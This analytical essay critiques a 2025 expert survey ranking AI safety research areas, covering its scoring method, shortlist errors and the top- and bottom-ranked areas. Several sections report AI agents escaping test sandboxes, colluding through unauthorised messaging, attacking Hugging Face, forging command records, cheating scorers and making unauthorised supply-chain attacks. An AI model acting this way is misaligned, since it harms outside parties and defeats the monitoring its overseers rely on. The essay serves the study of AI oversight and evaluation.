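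- neglectedness: how much is already being spent, which determines how far an extra dollar raises the total

With these definitions, the product is the good done per extra dollar or per extra person. Suppose solving a problem would save 10,000 lives, the world spends $50 million on it, and doubling that spending would solve 5% of it. The extra $50 million would then save 500 lives, or ten lives per million dollars. These numbers are made up, and real ones would be very uncertain, but the answer has a unit with a clear meaning, whereas a promise score of 19.70 does not.

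80,000 Hours also used to give solvability a qualitative score, but it switched to percentages, as *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains. Doubling the resources might reduce a problem's damage by 10% to 100% when progress is easy, but by only 1% when progress is slow. Easy and hard problems can therefore differ in solvability by a factor of ten to a hundred, which a scale from 1 to 5 can't express.

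The same thing could happen in the survey. For example, $10 million might solve 2% of the problem in one area and 40% in another, equally important area. A respondent who considers 2% a significant, measurable advance could agree with the tractability statement for the first area (a rating of 4) and strongly agree for the second (a rating of 5). The second grant would still achieve 20 times as much, assuming that benefit is proportional to progress.

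The whole ranking is compressed in this way. The highest promise score, 21.25, is about four and a half times the lowest, 4.67. A dollar spent on the top-ranked area could do far more than four and a half times as much good as a dollar spent on the bottom-ranked one, but the ratings can't show how much more.

Treating the ratings as probabilities doesn't help much. If each mean could be converted into the chance that its statement is true, and the two chances were independent, their product would be the chance that both statements are true. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show how much harm the money prevents.

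Taking a mean also treats the steps between answers as equal. Answers of 3 and 5 produce the same mean as two answers of 4, which is only right if moving from "neutral" to "agree" adds as much as moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". Researchers often average agreement scales anyway, and the results can still be a useful rough guide.

### Why the starting number matters

The authors could just as well have coded the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5. This would lower every mean by one point, which would not affect a ranking by a single mean but can change the order when two means are multiplied.

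O'Brien and colleagues name *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of governance practices by Schuett and colleagues, as an inspiration for their method. That survey used a different coding, from −2 to +2. Average agreement across its 50 practices was 1.39, equivalent to 4.39 on a scale from 1 to 5. Because the survey measured agreement on a single scale and did not multiply ratings, the scale's starting number did not affect how the practices ranked.

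The table shows how each coding affects three areas from the 2025 ranking. Tamper-proofing means seals and enclosures that reveal or prevent physical interference with hardware. Loss landscape analysis uses mathematics to study how training algorithms search for settings that reduce a model's errors. The products are calculated from unrounded means.

| Research area | Coded 1 to 5 | Coded 0 to 4 | Coded −2 to +2 |
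|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4.75 × 2.75 = 13.06 | 3.75 × 1.75 = 6.56 | 1.75 × −0.25 = −0.44 |
| Tamper-proofing | 3.57 × 3.57 = 12.76 | 2.57 × 2.57 = 6.61 | 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.33 |
| Loss landscape analysis | 2.00 × 2.33 = 4.67 | 1.00 × 1.33 = 1.33 | −1.00 × −0.67 = 0.67 |

Access control ranks above tamper-proofing on the published scale of 1 to 5, but would rank below it if the same answers were scored from 0 to 4. The change lowers each area's two mean ratings by one, which reduces their product by the sum of the original means, minus one. That sum is larger for access control (7.50) than for tamper-proofing (7.14), so access control's product falls more. In general, a scale that starts at 0 penalizes uneven ratings more.

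Multiplying the ratings doesn't work with the −2 to +2 coding, because two negative numbers have a positive product. Respondents on average disagreed with both statements about loss landscape analysis, so it would rank above both of the other areas despite coming last in the survey.

The scale should arguably start at 0, because an area should get no points if solving its problems would do nothing to prevent severe harm, however easy the work is. On the published 1-to-5 scale, an area where everyone strongly disagreed about importance and strongly agreed about tractability would score 1 × 5 = 5, more than loss landscape analysis got. On a 0-to-4 scale, it would score 0.

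The choice between these two scales matters little. Recalculating all 76 scores from 0 to 4 leaves the top eleven areas in the same order, and no area moves further than access control, which drops from 44th to 48th. A funder can ignore the starting number when two scores are far apart, but a gap of 0.3 points would be too small to mean anything even if more people had given ratings.

### The "15 most promising" areas

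The authors also published a shortlist of 15 areas. They say they kept only areas with a mean of at least 4.0, the number for "agree", on both importance and tractability. Two of the 15 areas fail this test, and two areas that pass it are missing:

| Place in the full ranking | Research area | Importance | Tractability | On the shortlist? | Meets the 4.0 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | Yes | No |
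| 12 | Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | Yes | No |
| 16 | Transparency, information asymmetries and communication protocols | 4.00 | 4.25 | No | Yes |
| 19 | Pluralistic value alignment | 4.00 | 4.00 | No | Yes |

The first missing area includes research on how AI agents' ability to inspect one another affects whether they cooperate. The second is about making a model accommodate several value systems at once.

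An area whose two means are both at least 4.0 has a product of at least 16, and only the top 19 areas score that high. Four of these, ranked 11th, 12th, 17th and 18th, have a mean tractability below 4.0. That leaves 15 areas that qualify, so the paper's count is correct but its list is wrong.

The printed shortlist is the first 15 rows of the full ranking. Perhaps the authors applied the rule correctly at some point, found 15 areas, and later copied the top 15 rows instead. This guess is supported by their discussion, where they give "evaluation methodology and metrics" as 12th. It is 14th in both printed tables but would be 12th on a correctly filtered list.

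Because of the error, the paper shortlists the area on LLM reasoning as one of the most promising while also listing it as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Someone deciding on a grant of that size gets contradictory guidance, which applying the 4.0 rule would fix. The printed list also cuts off between two areas with the same two mean scores, control mechanisms for untrusted models in 15th place and the transparency area in 16th.

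Even so, the corrected shortlist shouldn't be treated as a sharp boundary. Pluralistic value alignment only just meets the rule, based on four ratings per statement. If one of those raters had scored either statement one point lower, the area would have failed.

### Other ranks that don't match

The paper ranks research on finding hidden capabilities, meaning abilities that earlier tests missed, 6th in its tables but 7th in its discussion of that area. Elsewhere in the discussion, it ranks multi-agent metrics 7th.

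A second mismatch may be connected. The authors give the tractability of multi-agent security as 4.14 in the text but 4.00 in the tables, where it is the mean of six ratings. Six whole-number ratings can't average 4.14, but adding a seventh rating of 5 would produce that figure. It would also lift multi-agent security above hidden capabilities, which would fall to 7th. So the text may contain numbers from an earlier version of the data. Alternatively, the authors may have copied the 4.14 from multi-agent metrics, which they discuss in the same sentence. This explanation is simpler and fits better with their statement that multi-agent security came 8th.

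Evaluation methodology has the fourth-lowest combined variance, although the authors say it has the second-lowest. It is second in their table of the five areas with the most agreement, but that table lists the area with the lowest variance last. All five areas are in the top 15, but the authors say four are.

None of these slips changes a promise score in the full table, so that table is the better source for citing a rank or for finding the shortlist with the 4.0 rule.

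### Corrections and raw data

O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have corrected the shortlist. In January 2026 the preprint's public record still had only the original version of 27 May 2025, with no data or code. IAPS's page for the survey had no correction notice and no link to the ratings. The abstract on the ICML website doesn't include the shortlist.

The published results consist mainly of means and numbers of ratings. The authors calculated standard deviations to see how far respondents agreed, but they printed variances for only the five areas with the most agreement and the ten with the most disagreement. For most of the other areas, readers can't tell whether a mean of 4 comes from respondents who agreed or who were split.

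Without individual answers, readers also can't match each person's importance rating to their tractability rating. Nine people rated the oversight of LLM agents. Multiplying each person's two ratings and averaging the nine results would give a promise score between 19.44 and 20.00, depending on who gave which answers. That would keep the area between its neighbours' published scores of 20.19 and 19.13, but the same check isn't possible for most areas.

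A more serious problem is that respondents rated different categories, so a category might score well partly because generous raters chose it. With a record of each person's ratings, a statistician could try to adjust for this, at least where people rated more than one category. Readers could also use that record to check the claim that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, which they can't do with means alone.

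O'Brien and colleagues promised respondents in the questionnaire that they would publish "aggregated and anonymized results", and the published tables are consistent with that promise. Releasing individual answers could also threaten privacy, because in a small field with only three raters, colleagues might guess who gave which answer. Saeri and colleagues, by contrast, state that all the data from their 2026 study of AI risks are public on the Open Science Framework, a website for sharing research materials. To reduce the privacy risk, O'Brien and colleagues could publish how many people gave each answer for each area, without linking one person's answers across areas. These counts would show where respondents were split, but they wouldn't be enough to adjust for raters who tended to give high scores.

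## Which research areas ranked highest?

Most of the highest-ranked areas involve finding out what AI systems can do or monitoring what they do. The table shows the first 15 rows of the full ranking, including the 11th and 12th, which fall short of the paper's 4.0 minimum. Many of the mean ratings come from only three or four respondents.

| Rank | Research area | Promise score | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
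|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
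| 6 | Finding and dealing with hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 18.59 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
| 7 | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 18.35 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 18.29 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities | 18.06 | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 18.00 | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) |
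| 11 | Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 17.63 | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) |
| 12 | Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 17.50 | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 17.50 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| 14 | Evaluation methodology and metrics | 17.40 | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 17.00 | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) |

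### Forecasting new abilities

Researchers in the top-ranked area try to predict what a model will be able to do as developers make it larger and train it on more data. Some abilities, such as reasoning in several steps, appeared unexpectedly as models grew. Researchers often use scaling laws, which are curves that relate a model's performance to its size, training data or computing power. They can fit a separate curve for each task, and they also study whether scale alone can produce a given ability. O'Brien and colleagues cite a method by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who showed that researchers can use small models' test results to predict new kinds of behaviour in larger ones. Other researchers look for tasks where models get worse as they grow.

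If developers and regulators know that a dangerous ability is coming, they can prepare for it before any model has it. All three people who rated this area's importance gave it a 5.

One respondent worried that the same research would help people build more capable AI, which could cancel out the safety benefit. This objection is serious because a company could use a curve that predicts when a model will gain an ability to work out how much it must spend to get there. The respondent suggested helping independent researchers and academic laboratories work with the most advanced models. That would spread the knowledge beyond the large developers, but those developers could still read any published results.

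The worry doesn't show up in the ratings. Anyone who thought the two effects cancelled out should have disagreed that solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and nobody did. But four people rated tractability and only three rated importance, so the worried respondent may have been the one who didn't rate importance.

By 2026 there was enough data to extrapolate past progress, but new models kept departing from the trend. One example is *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI works out how long a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking problems, then estimates how long a task, measured in that expert time, a model can complete 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

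In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months among leading models. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate means nearly a threefold increase and the second nearly a sixfold one. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

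AISI stresses that its curve is not a prediction, and says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. Even a reliable curve would answer only part of the question in the top-ranked area, because it would give a task length but not show which new abilities will appear.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks ranked second. Evaluators check whether a model knows enough about hazardous materials to help someone misuse them. A model adds little risk if it only repeats what anyone can look up, so it is useful to compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports one such comparison, in which non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet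 to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus from scratch. The result comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems.

In the third-ranked area, evaluators test abilities that could help a model mislead people. These include deception, making hidden plans ("scheming"), persuasion and situational awareness, which is how much the model can work out about its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which models deceived their users and then hid the deception.

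Cyber evaluations, which ranked fifth, measure whether a model can understand, attack or defend computer systems. The ninth-ranked area, quantifying cyber threats, adds threat modelling, which means working out who could do what damage with such a model. The model might act alone or make a human attacker more effective.

By May 2026, existing cyber tests had become almost too easy for the best models. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest hacking problems on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. These problems would take an expert about eight hours or more. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a task length.

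AISI also has two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a long attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. No one defends these networks, and the model starts with access to them, so it might do much worse against a well-protected company. AISI is building harder ranges with active defences. If a funder pays for a new cyber test, it will therefore probably go out of date quickly, perhaps within the survey's two-year period.

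O'Brien and colleagues say that six of the top ten areas focus on better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The count is right if it includes the four areas above, hidden capabilities (6th) and multi-agent metrics (7th). Multi-agent metrics fits only partly, because it is mostly about how agents interact with each other.

The count also depends on how the authors divided the list. Cyber evaluations and cyber threats are in different categories, but much of the work is the same. If the authors had merged them, cyber would have one place in the top ten instead of two. But four people scored each area, and the two areas got similar scores. If the two groups didn't overlap much, this mildly confirms that specialists value the work.

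The authors also conclude that this kind of research gets too little money for its importance. The high tractability ratings suggest that more money would help, but they can't show a shortage because respondents didn't say how much the research already gets. The authors mention $25 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder, for testing LLM agents on realistic tasks, which is two and a half times the $10 million in the tractability statement.

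### Comparison with the 2023 survey

The authors say their result corroborates the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Schuett and colleagues studied "AGI labs", companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks). They invited 92 experts, and 51 (55.4%) answered in April and May 2023. About half the respondents worked at AGI labs, and most of the others in academia or for non-profits and think tanks.

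Respondents rated 50 statements about what the labs should do. For dangerous-capability evaluations, 98% agreed that labs should carry them out, nobody disagreed, and the mean rating was 1.9 on a scale from −2 to +2. Six other practices also reached 98% agreement. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Schuett and colleagues suspect that agreement was so high partly because the statements were abstract and didn't specify how a lab would carry out each practice.

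The two surveys are consistent, but they don't corroborate each other, because Schuett and colleagues asked what companies should do, while O'Brien and colleagues asked where research money would help. Someone could strongly agree that every company should test its models while thinking that the existing tests are good enough, or that another $10 million would barely improve them.

The 2023 survey better addresses what happens after a test. Respondents gave a mean rating of 1.6 to the statement that labs should pause development if they detect dangerous capabilities. The mean was 1.4 among people at the labs and 1.9 among everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues note that it is still unclear exactly what labs should do when they find such a capability. This matters for the 2025 importance ratings because a test reduces harm only if someone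 acts on the result, and respondents had to assume that someone would.

### Overseeing agents

Nine people rated research on automated tools for overseeing LLM agents, more than twice as many as rated any of the three areas ranked above it. Respondents thought this work would benefit strongly from more funding, but they noted that it overlaps with ordinary surveillance and wanted funders to favour monitoring outside direct government control. This condition seems reasonable, since a record of everything an agent does for someone also contains a lot of information about that person, but it may leave most of the monitoring to the companies that run the agents.

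In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when agents broke out of their isolated test environments and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it already had software to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works, but wasn't running it on these evaluations. When OpenAI later ran its current monitor on the records, it concluded that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

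People had also missed earlier signs. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent use an improvised message board and get forbidden internet access, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not realise what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool had sent OpenAI an alert on 27 June. Better tools would not have been enough, because someone also has to understand a warning and have the authority to stop the work.

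OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After an alert of the highest severity, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The incident also strengthens the case for one of the less popular ideas in the 2023 survey, that labs should treat internal deployments like external ones. That statement got a mean score of 1.0, compared with an average of 1.39 for all 50 statements. OpenAI says it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all of its internal tests, and that this contributed to the incident.

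Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) states that their investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so they didn't check OpenAI's claim that its monitor would have caught the agents in time.

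METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also shows why people can't do this kind of oversight by hand. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. These were small and obvious trials, but a monitor that relies on such records needs a way to detect forgeries. Independent testing of monitors has begun, with AISI reporting in July 2026 that it was attacking leading AI companies' internal monitors to find their weaknesses.

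This is evidence that agent oversight is important, although the damage OpenAI reports is far below the survey's threshold for severe harm. The evidence does not show whether the respondents were right about what another $10 million would achieve. Finding out would require spending the money and measuring the results.

METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits in its investigation. At that rate, $10 million would cover the computing for about 25 such investigations, but not the staff. The money also wouldn't guarantee access to a company's records, which METR had only because OpenAI agreed to it.

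### Groups of agents

Three of the top 11 areas concern interactions between AI agents. Researchers working on multi-agent metrics (7th) try to measure whether an agent tends to cooperate and whether others can coerce or exploit it, as well as traits such as altruism and spite. Researchers in multi-agent security (8th) study how several systems can bypass safeguards together and whether a few malicious agents can destabilise a larger group.

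The 11th-ranked area covers behaviour that appears only in groups of agents, such as coordinated strategies. It also includes failures that affect many agents at once because they run on the same model.

The category's other three areas ranked 16th to 18th. One is about detecting collusion between agents, and another is about networks of agents that could become unstable, for example in finance or energy grids. All six areas ranked in the top 30, which the authors take as a sign of growing concern about multi-agent risks. But a survey that ran only once can't show that concern is growing. The six high ranks are also weaker evidence than they seem, because no more than seven people rated any of these areas, and probably much the same people rated all six.

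Events since the survey have supported these respondents' concern. According to METR, about 1,200 of the OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately, found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents risked their own tasks in experiments that produced information for the others. METR concludes that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

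OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of earlier training in which agents had permission to work together. It also found that agents were too willing to take on one another's goals. In one case, an agent recognised that an action was unauthorised and stopped, but then went ahead after another agent posted its approval. Some agents refused to take part.

One internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. This is consistent with the concern about shared failures in the 11th-ranked area, but it doesn't show that a more even mix of models would have behaved better. OpenAI is building training exercises to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but it hasn't reported how well they work.

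### Finding hidden abilities and designing better tests

All five areas in the science of AI evaluation ranked in the top 30, at 6th, 14th, 22nd, 24th and 25th. O'Brien and colleagues overlooked this when they wrote that only domain-specific evaluations matched the multi-agent category in having every area in the top 30. Their web summary does say that experts strongly valued the science of evaluation. This finding is better supported than the one about multi-agent research, because between 14 and 16 people rated each of the five areas.

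Research on hidden capabilities ranks highest of the five, with 16 ratings on each statement. The published means and variances imply that all 16 people agreed or strongly agreed that the area is tractable, and that 15 agreed or strongly agreed that it is important, while one was neutral. No other area in the top ten has support from so many people.

Respondents suggested looking for hidden abilities through exercises that set a "red team" of attackers against a "blue team" of defenders. They also suggested building model organisms, which are simplified models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. AISI has since used an "auditing game" to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

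One respondent said it may be possible to detect an ability researchers already suspect, but much harder to find one nobody expects. A test for hacking skill, for instance, is unlikely to uncover an unexpected ability in something else.

Evaluators can also underestimate a model that isn't hiding anything. In 2026 AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable agents appear and how fast AI seems to be progressing. This problem falls partly under the 14th-ranked area, evaluation methodology, which studies what to measure and under what conditions.

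Respondents saw many opportunities for measurable progress in evaluation methodology. Several wanted to borrow from experimental psychology, for example by checking that a test measures what it is meant to measure and by ruling out other explanations for a result. Others saw an urgent need for software to automate more of the work. One wrote that "anything that can bring clarity and focus" to the science of evaluation would help enormously. The ratings match these comments, as the published variances imply that two people were neutral on each statement and everyone else agreed.

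The Hugging Face incident is another reason to care about test design, because flaws in a test helped cause a real attack. The agents were working on 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. METR explains that some tasks were impossible by mistake, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a particular security flaw is exploitable. The agents kept trying anyway, and according to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed on their message board came from the unsolved 198. Much of what they did was an attempt to fool the automatic scorer.

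Cheating occurs in OpenAI's evaluations, and AISI also found it in all of its own cyber capability evaluations, which makes a high score harder to interpret. In a routine cyber test, AISI also discovered that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Evaluators now have to keep their tests secure as well as informative, but the survey's descriptions of evaluation research include very little about this.

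AISI has started to measure what agents do without instructions, as well as what they can do. In simulations it reported in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A test of ability alone would not detect this difference, because equally skilled models may differ in how often they misuse their skills.

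### Conflicting values and the inside of a model

The tenth-ranked area, managing conflicts between values, differs from the other nine in the top ten. A model may have to weigh one person's privacy against another's safety, or honesty against kindness. Researchers try to train models to balance several objectives at once, or design procedures for deliberating about such conflicts. Four people rated the area, giving it a mean importance score of 4.50.

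That is surprisingly high for a question about severe harm. Perhaps the raters were thinking of AI systems that make decisions for large numbers of people, but the paper doesn't report any comments on this area or discuss why it did so well.

Research on the validity of interpretability methods ranked 13th. Researchers in this area study when to believe an explanation of what is happening inside a model. They develop criteria and benchmarks for this, and check whether a method remains reliable when someone uses it to change the model's behaviour. This is useful groundwork for the other interpretability areas, since a convincing but wrong explanation could make people trust a dangerous model.

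The 12th-ranked area is the study of how LLMs reason and where their reasoning fails, including their reasoning about causes and about other people. All three raters of its importance gave it a 5. The divide between practical evaluation and theory is less clear than the authors claim, because this area is basic science and so is much of the top-ranked area, on new abilities. The authors fairly count nine of the top 15 areas, including the top-ranked one, as emphasising evaluation, detection or monitoring.

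Research on LLM reasoning also matters for the chain-of-thought monitoring that OpenAI has required more widely since the attack. The monitor reads a model's written reasoning, so it works best when that text reflects how the model reaches its decisions. If it doesn't, a model could do something dangerous while its written reasoning looks harmless.

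## Which areas ranked lowest, and which were judged important but hard?

Seven of the ten lowest-ranked areas are theoretical, if control theory counts as theory. The other three are practical methods for training a model, changing its behaviour or stopping people from copying it. Some of the 29 unranked areas might have scored lower.

| Rank | Research area | What researchers work on | Promise score | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
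|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | Targeted modification of LLM behaviour | Changing one behaviour, or making a model "unlearn" something, without damaging the rest | 9.00 | 3.00 (4) | 3.00 (5) |
| 68 | Theoretical foundations of deep learning | Explaining mathematically why neural networks do well on new data | 8.89 | 2.67 (3) | 3.33 (3) |
| 69 | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Training a model on an AI system's judgements of its answers | 8.68 | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 (10) |
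| 70 | Limits of transformers | Working out what kinds of reasoning the standard LLM design can support | 8.56 | 2.33 (3) | 3.67 (3) |
| 71 | Causal incentives | Using models of cause and effect to find out what an AI system has an incentive to do | 8.41 | 2.90 (10) | 2.90 (10) |
| 72 | Control theory applications | Keeping AI-driven physical systems stable with feedback controllers | 8.04 | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) |
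| 73 | Model robustness and oracle protection | Stopping people from reconstructing a model by sending it queries | 8.00 | 3.00 (4) | 2.67 (3) |
| 74 | Double descent and overparameterization | Explaining why errors can fall, rise and fall again as models grow | 6.67 | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimization algorithms | Finding out which of many possible solutions a training algorithm favours | 6.22 | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) |
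| 76 | Optimization and loss landscape analysis | Studying how training algorithms search for settings that reduce errors | 4.67 | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) |

Only three people rated each of the bottom three areas, so their order means very little. If one rater had given loss landscape analysis one more point on each statement, it would have tied with implicit bias. A fourth rater who strongly agreed with both statements would have raised its score to 8.25, still only 72nd place, and two such raters would have raised it to 60th.

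The low ranks of AI feedback, causal incentives and control theory are more reliable because at least ten people rated each statement. One additional enthusiastic rater would have moved AI feedback only from 69th to 64th. But respondents didn't always agree about areas with low mean scores. For causal incentives, the published variance implies that at least three of the ten raters thought $10 million would bring measurable advances, and at least three thought it wouldn't.

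O'Brien and colleagues don't report why AI feedback ranked so low. Perhaps respondents thought developers would pay for it anyway, because it saves them the cost of human judgements. This could explain the low tractability rating, but not the neutral importance rating.

### Did practical work beat theory?

The 2025 survey concludes that respondents preferred practical evaluation to theory, and cites the low rankings of double descent, implicit bias and loss landscape analysis as examples. The fourth area in the same category, the theoretical foundations of deep learning, also ranked near the bottom. But the same three people probably rated all four areas, so these rankings are weak evidence for that conclusion.

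The evidence is better for the category on theoretical foundations and provable safety, where between 10 and 12 people rated each of the six areas. These areas ranked from 45th to 72nd. They include embedded agency and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement.

Respondents seem to have rated the two kinds of theory low for different reasons. The four deep-learning areas average 2.33 for importance and 2.83 for tractability, so the raters mostly doubted that success would prevent severe harm. The six areas on provable safety average 3.50 for importance and 3.04 for tractability, so the raters leaned towards thinking the work matters but were less sure what $10 million could achieve in two years. Asking about ten years of funding might have narrowed the gap between practice and theory.

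Some theoretical work did well, with "Theoretical foundations for evaluation" ranking 24th based on 15 ratings for importance and 16 for tractability. Researchers in this area try to predict what a model can do from general principles instead of relying on benchmarks alone. The area scored 15.50, almost the same as the 15.45 for improving evaluation robustness, which covers practical problems such as test questions leaking into a model's training data. Evaluation specialists apparently didn't prefer practical work to theory.

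Besides AI feedback and targeted modification, several other very practical methods ranked low. Work on limiting a model's ability to perform harmful tasks ranked 62nd. Adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs that an attacker has subtly altered, ranked 65th. Retrieval-augmented pre-training, where a model learns to draw on outside documents, ranked 66th.

Averaging the published promise scores by category gives a clearer pattern:

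| Category | Ranked areas | Average promise score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific evaluations | 3 | 19.85 |
| Science of AI evaluation | 5 | 16.53 |
| Training and fine-tuning for alignment and safety | 7 | 12.39 |
| Scalable oversight and alignment techniques | 5 | 11.84 |
| Theoretical foundations and provable safety | 6 | 10.69 |
| General understanding of deep learning | 4 | 6.61 |

Theory ranks last, but training methods rank closer to provable safety than to evaluation. Respondents seem to have preferred measuring models to changing them, which explains more of the ranking than a preference for practice over theory does. The paper comes close to this point when it contrasts evaluation with "solutions aimed at root causes". Some of the difference may also be due to some raters being stricter than others.

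Measurement oddly ranked first on importance as well as tractability. The importance statement assumes the research succeeds, so a reliable way to remove a dangerous ability should prevent more harm than a reliable way to detect it. Yet targeted modification scored a neutral 3.00.

One possible reason is that people can undo such changes. In their 2026 agenda for AI security, Gekker and colleagues cite research showing that a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards while leaving its abilities intact. Raters who had this in mind may have found it hard to imagine the problem being solved.

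### Important but hard

The survey also lists nine areas with a mean importance of at least 4.0 but much lower tractability. Between three and nine people rated each statement.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Overall rank | What it would protect or reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 | Limits who can reach a model's weights, and how |
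| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 | Shows whether someone has tampered with hardware, software or outside components |
| Mechanistic understanding of LLM reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 | Shows how a model reasons and where it fails |
| Preventing model self-exfiltration | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 | Stops a model from copying its own weights to other machines |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 | Keeps stolen weights unreadable |
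| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 | Protects weights and data while a computer is using them |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 | Shows whether someone has corrupted a model or its training data |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 | Reveals information that a model has but leaves out of its answers |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 | Lets people guide AI on tasks too complex for them to judge directly |

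The paper gives three different counts of the areas judged important but hard. The summary mentions eight, the table lists nine, and the discussion refers to the ten largest gaps between importance and tractability. In the full results, those ten are the nine in the table plus limiting a model's ability to perform harmful tasks, whose mean importance of 3.60 is below the table's cut-off. The summary describes its eight areas as either security engineering or deep understanding of models. Iterated distillation and amplification is neither, so it is probably the one missing from the summary.

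The summary also calls the eight areas "not tractable", which is too strong. Only access control and self-exfiltration have a mean tractability rating below the neutral 3.0, and LLM reasoning is halfway between "neutral" and "agree". The gap isn't a good measure of difficulty, because the top-ranked area in the survey has a gap of 0.75, almost the same as the 0.78 for iterated distillation and amplification.

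### Why $10 million may not be enough

Security is expensive partly because the protection needed depends on the attacker. A defence that stops ordinary criminals may fail against a foreign intelligence service. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo discuss how hard it is to defend advanced AI against governments with vast resources.

Model weights are also hard to secure because the computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, so encrypting the stored file isn't enough. Confidential computing addresses this by running the model inside a protected part of the processor. Gekker and colleagues warn that even the most advanced such systems depend on dozens of components, and that an attacker who compromises any one of them may be able to reach the weights. Some of those components come from outside suppliers, so supply-chain integrity matters too.

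A more ambitious solution is a sealed hardware module that stores the weights and does all the model's calculations inside. It would have no operating system, and outsiders could only send it inputs and receive outputs. Gekker and colleagues cite industry estimates of 18 months to four years just to develop casing that withstands tampering by a government. They think the complete module is probably several years from production. It would also need a new chip that runs large models without slowing them down much. A two-year grant might pay for useful parts of this work but would be unlikely to produce the module.

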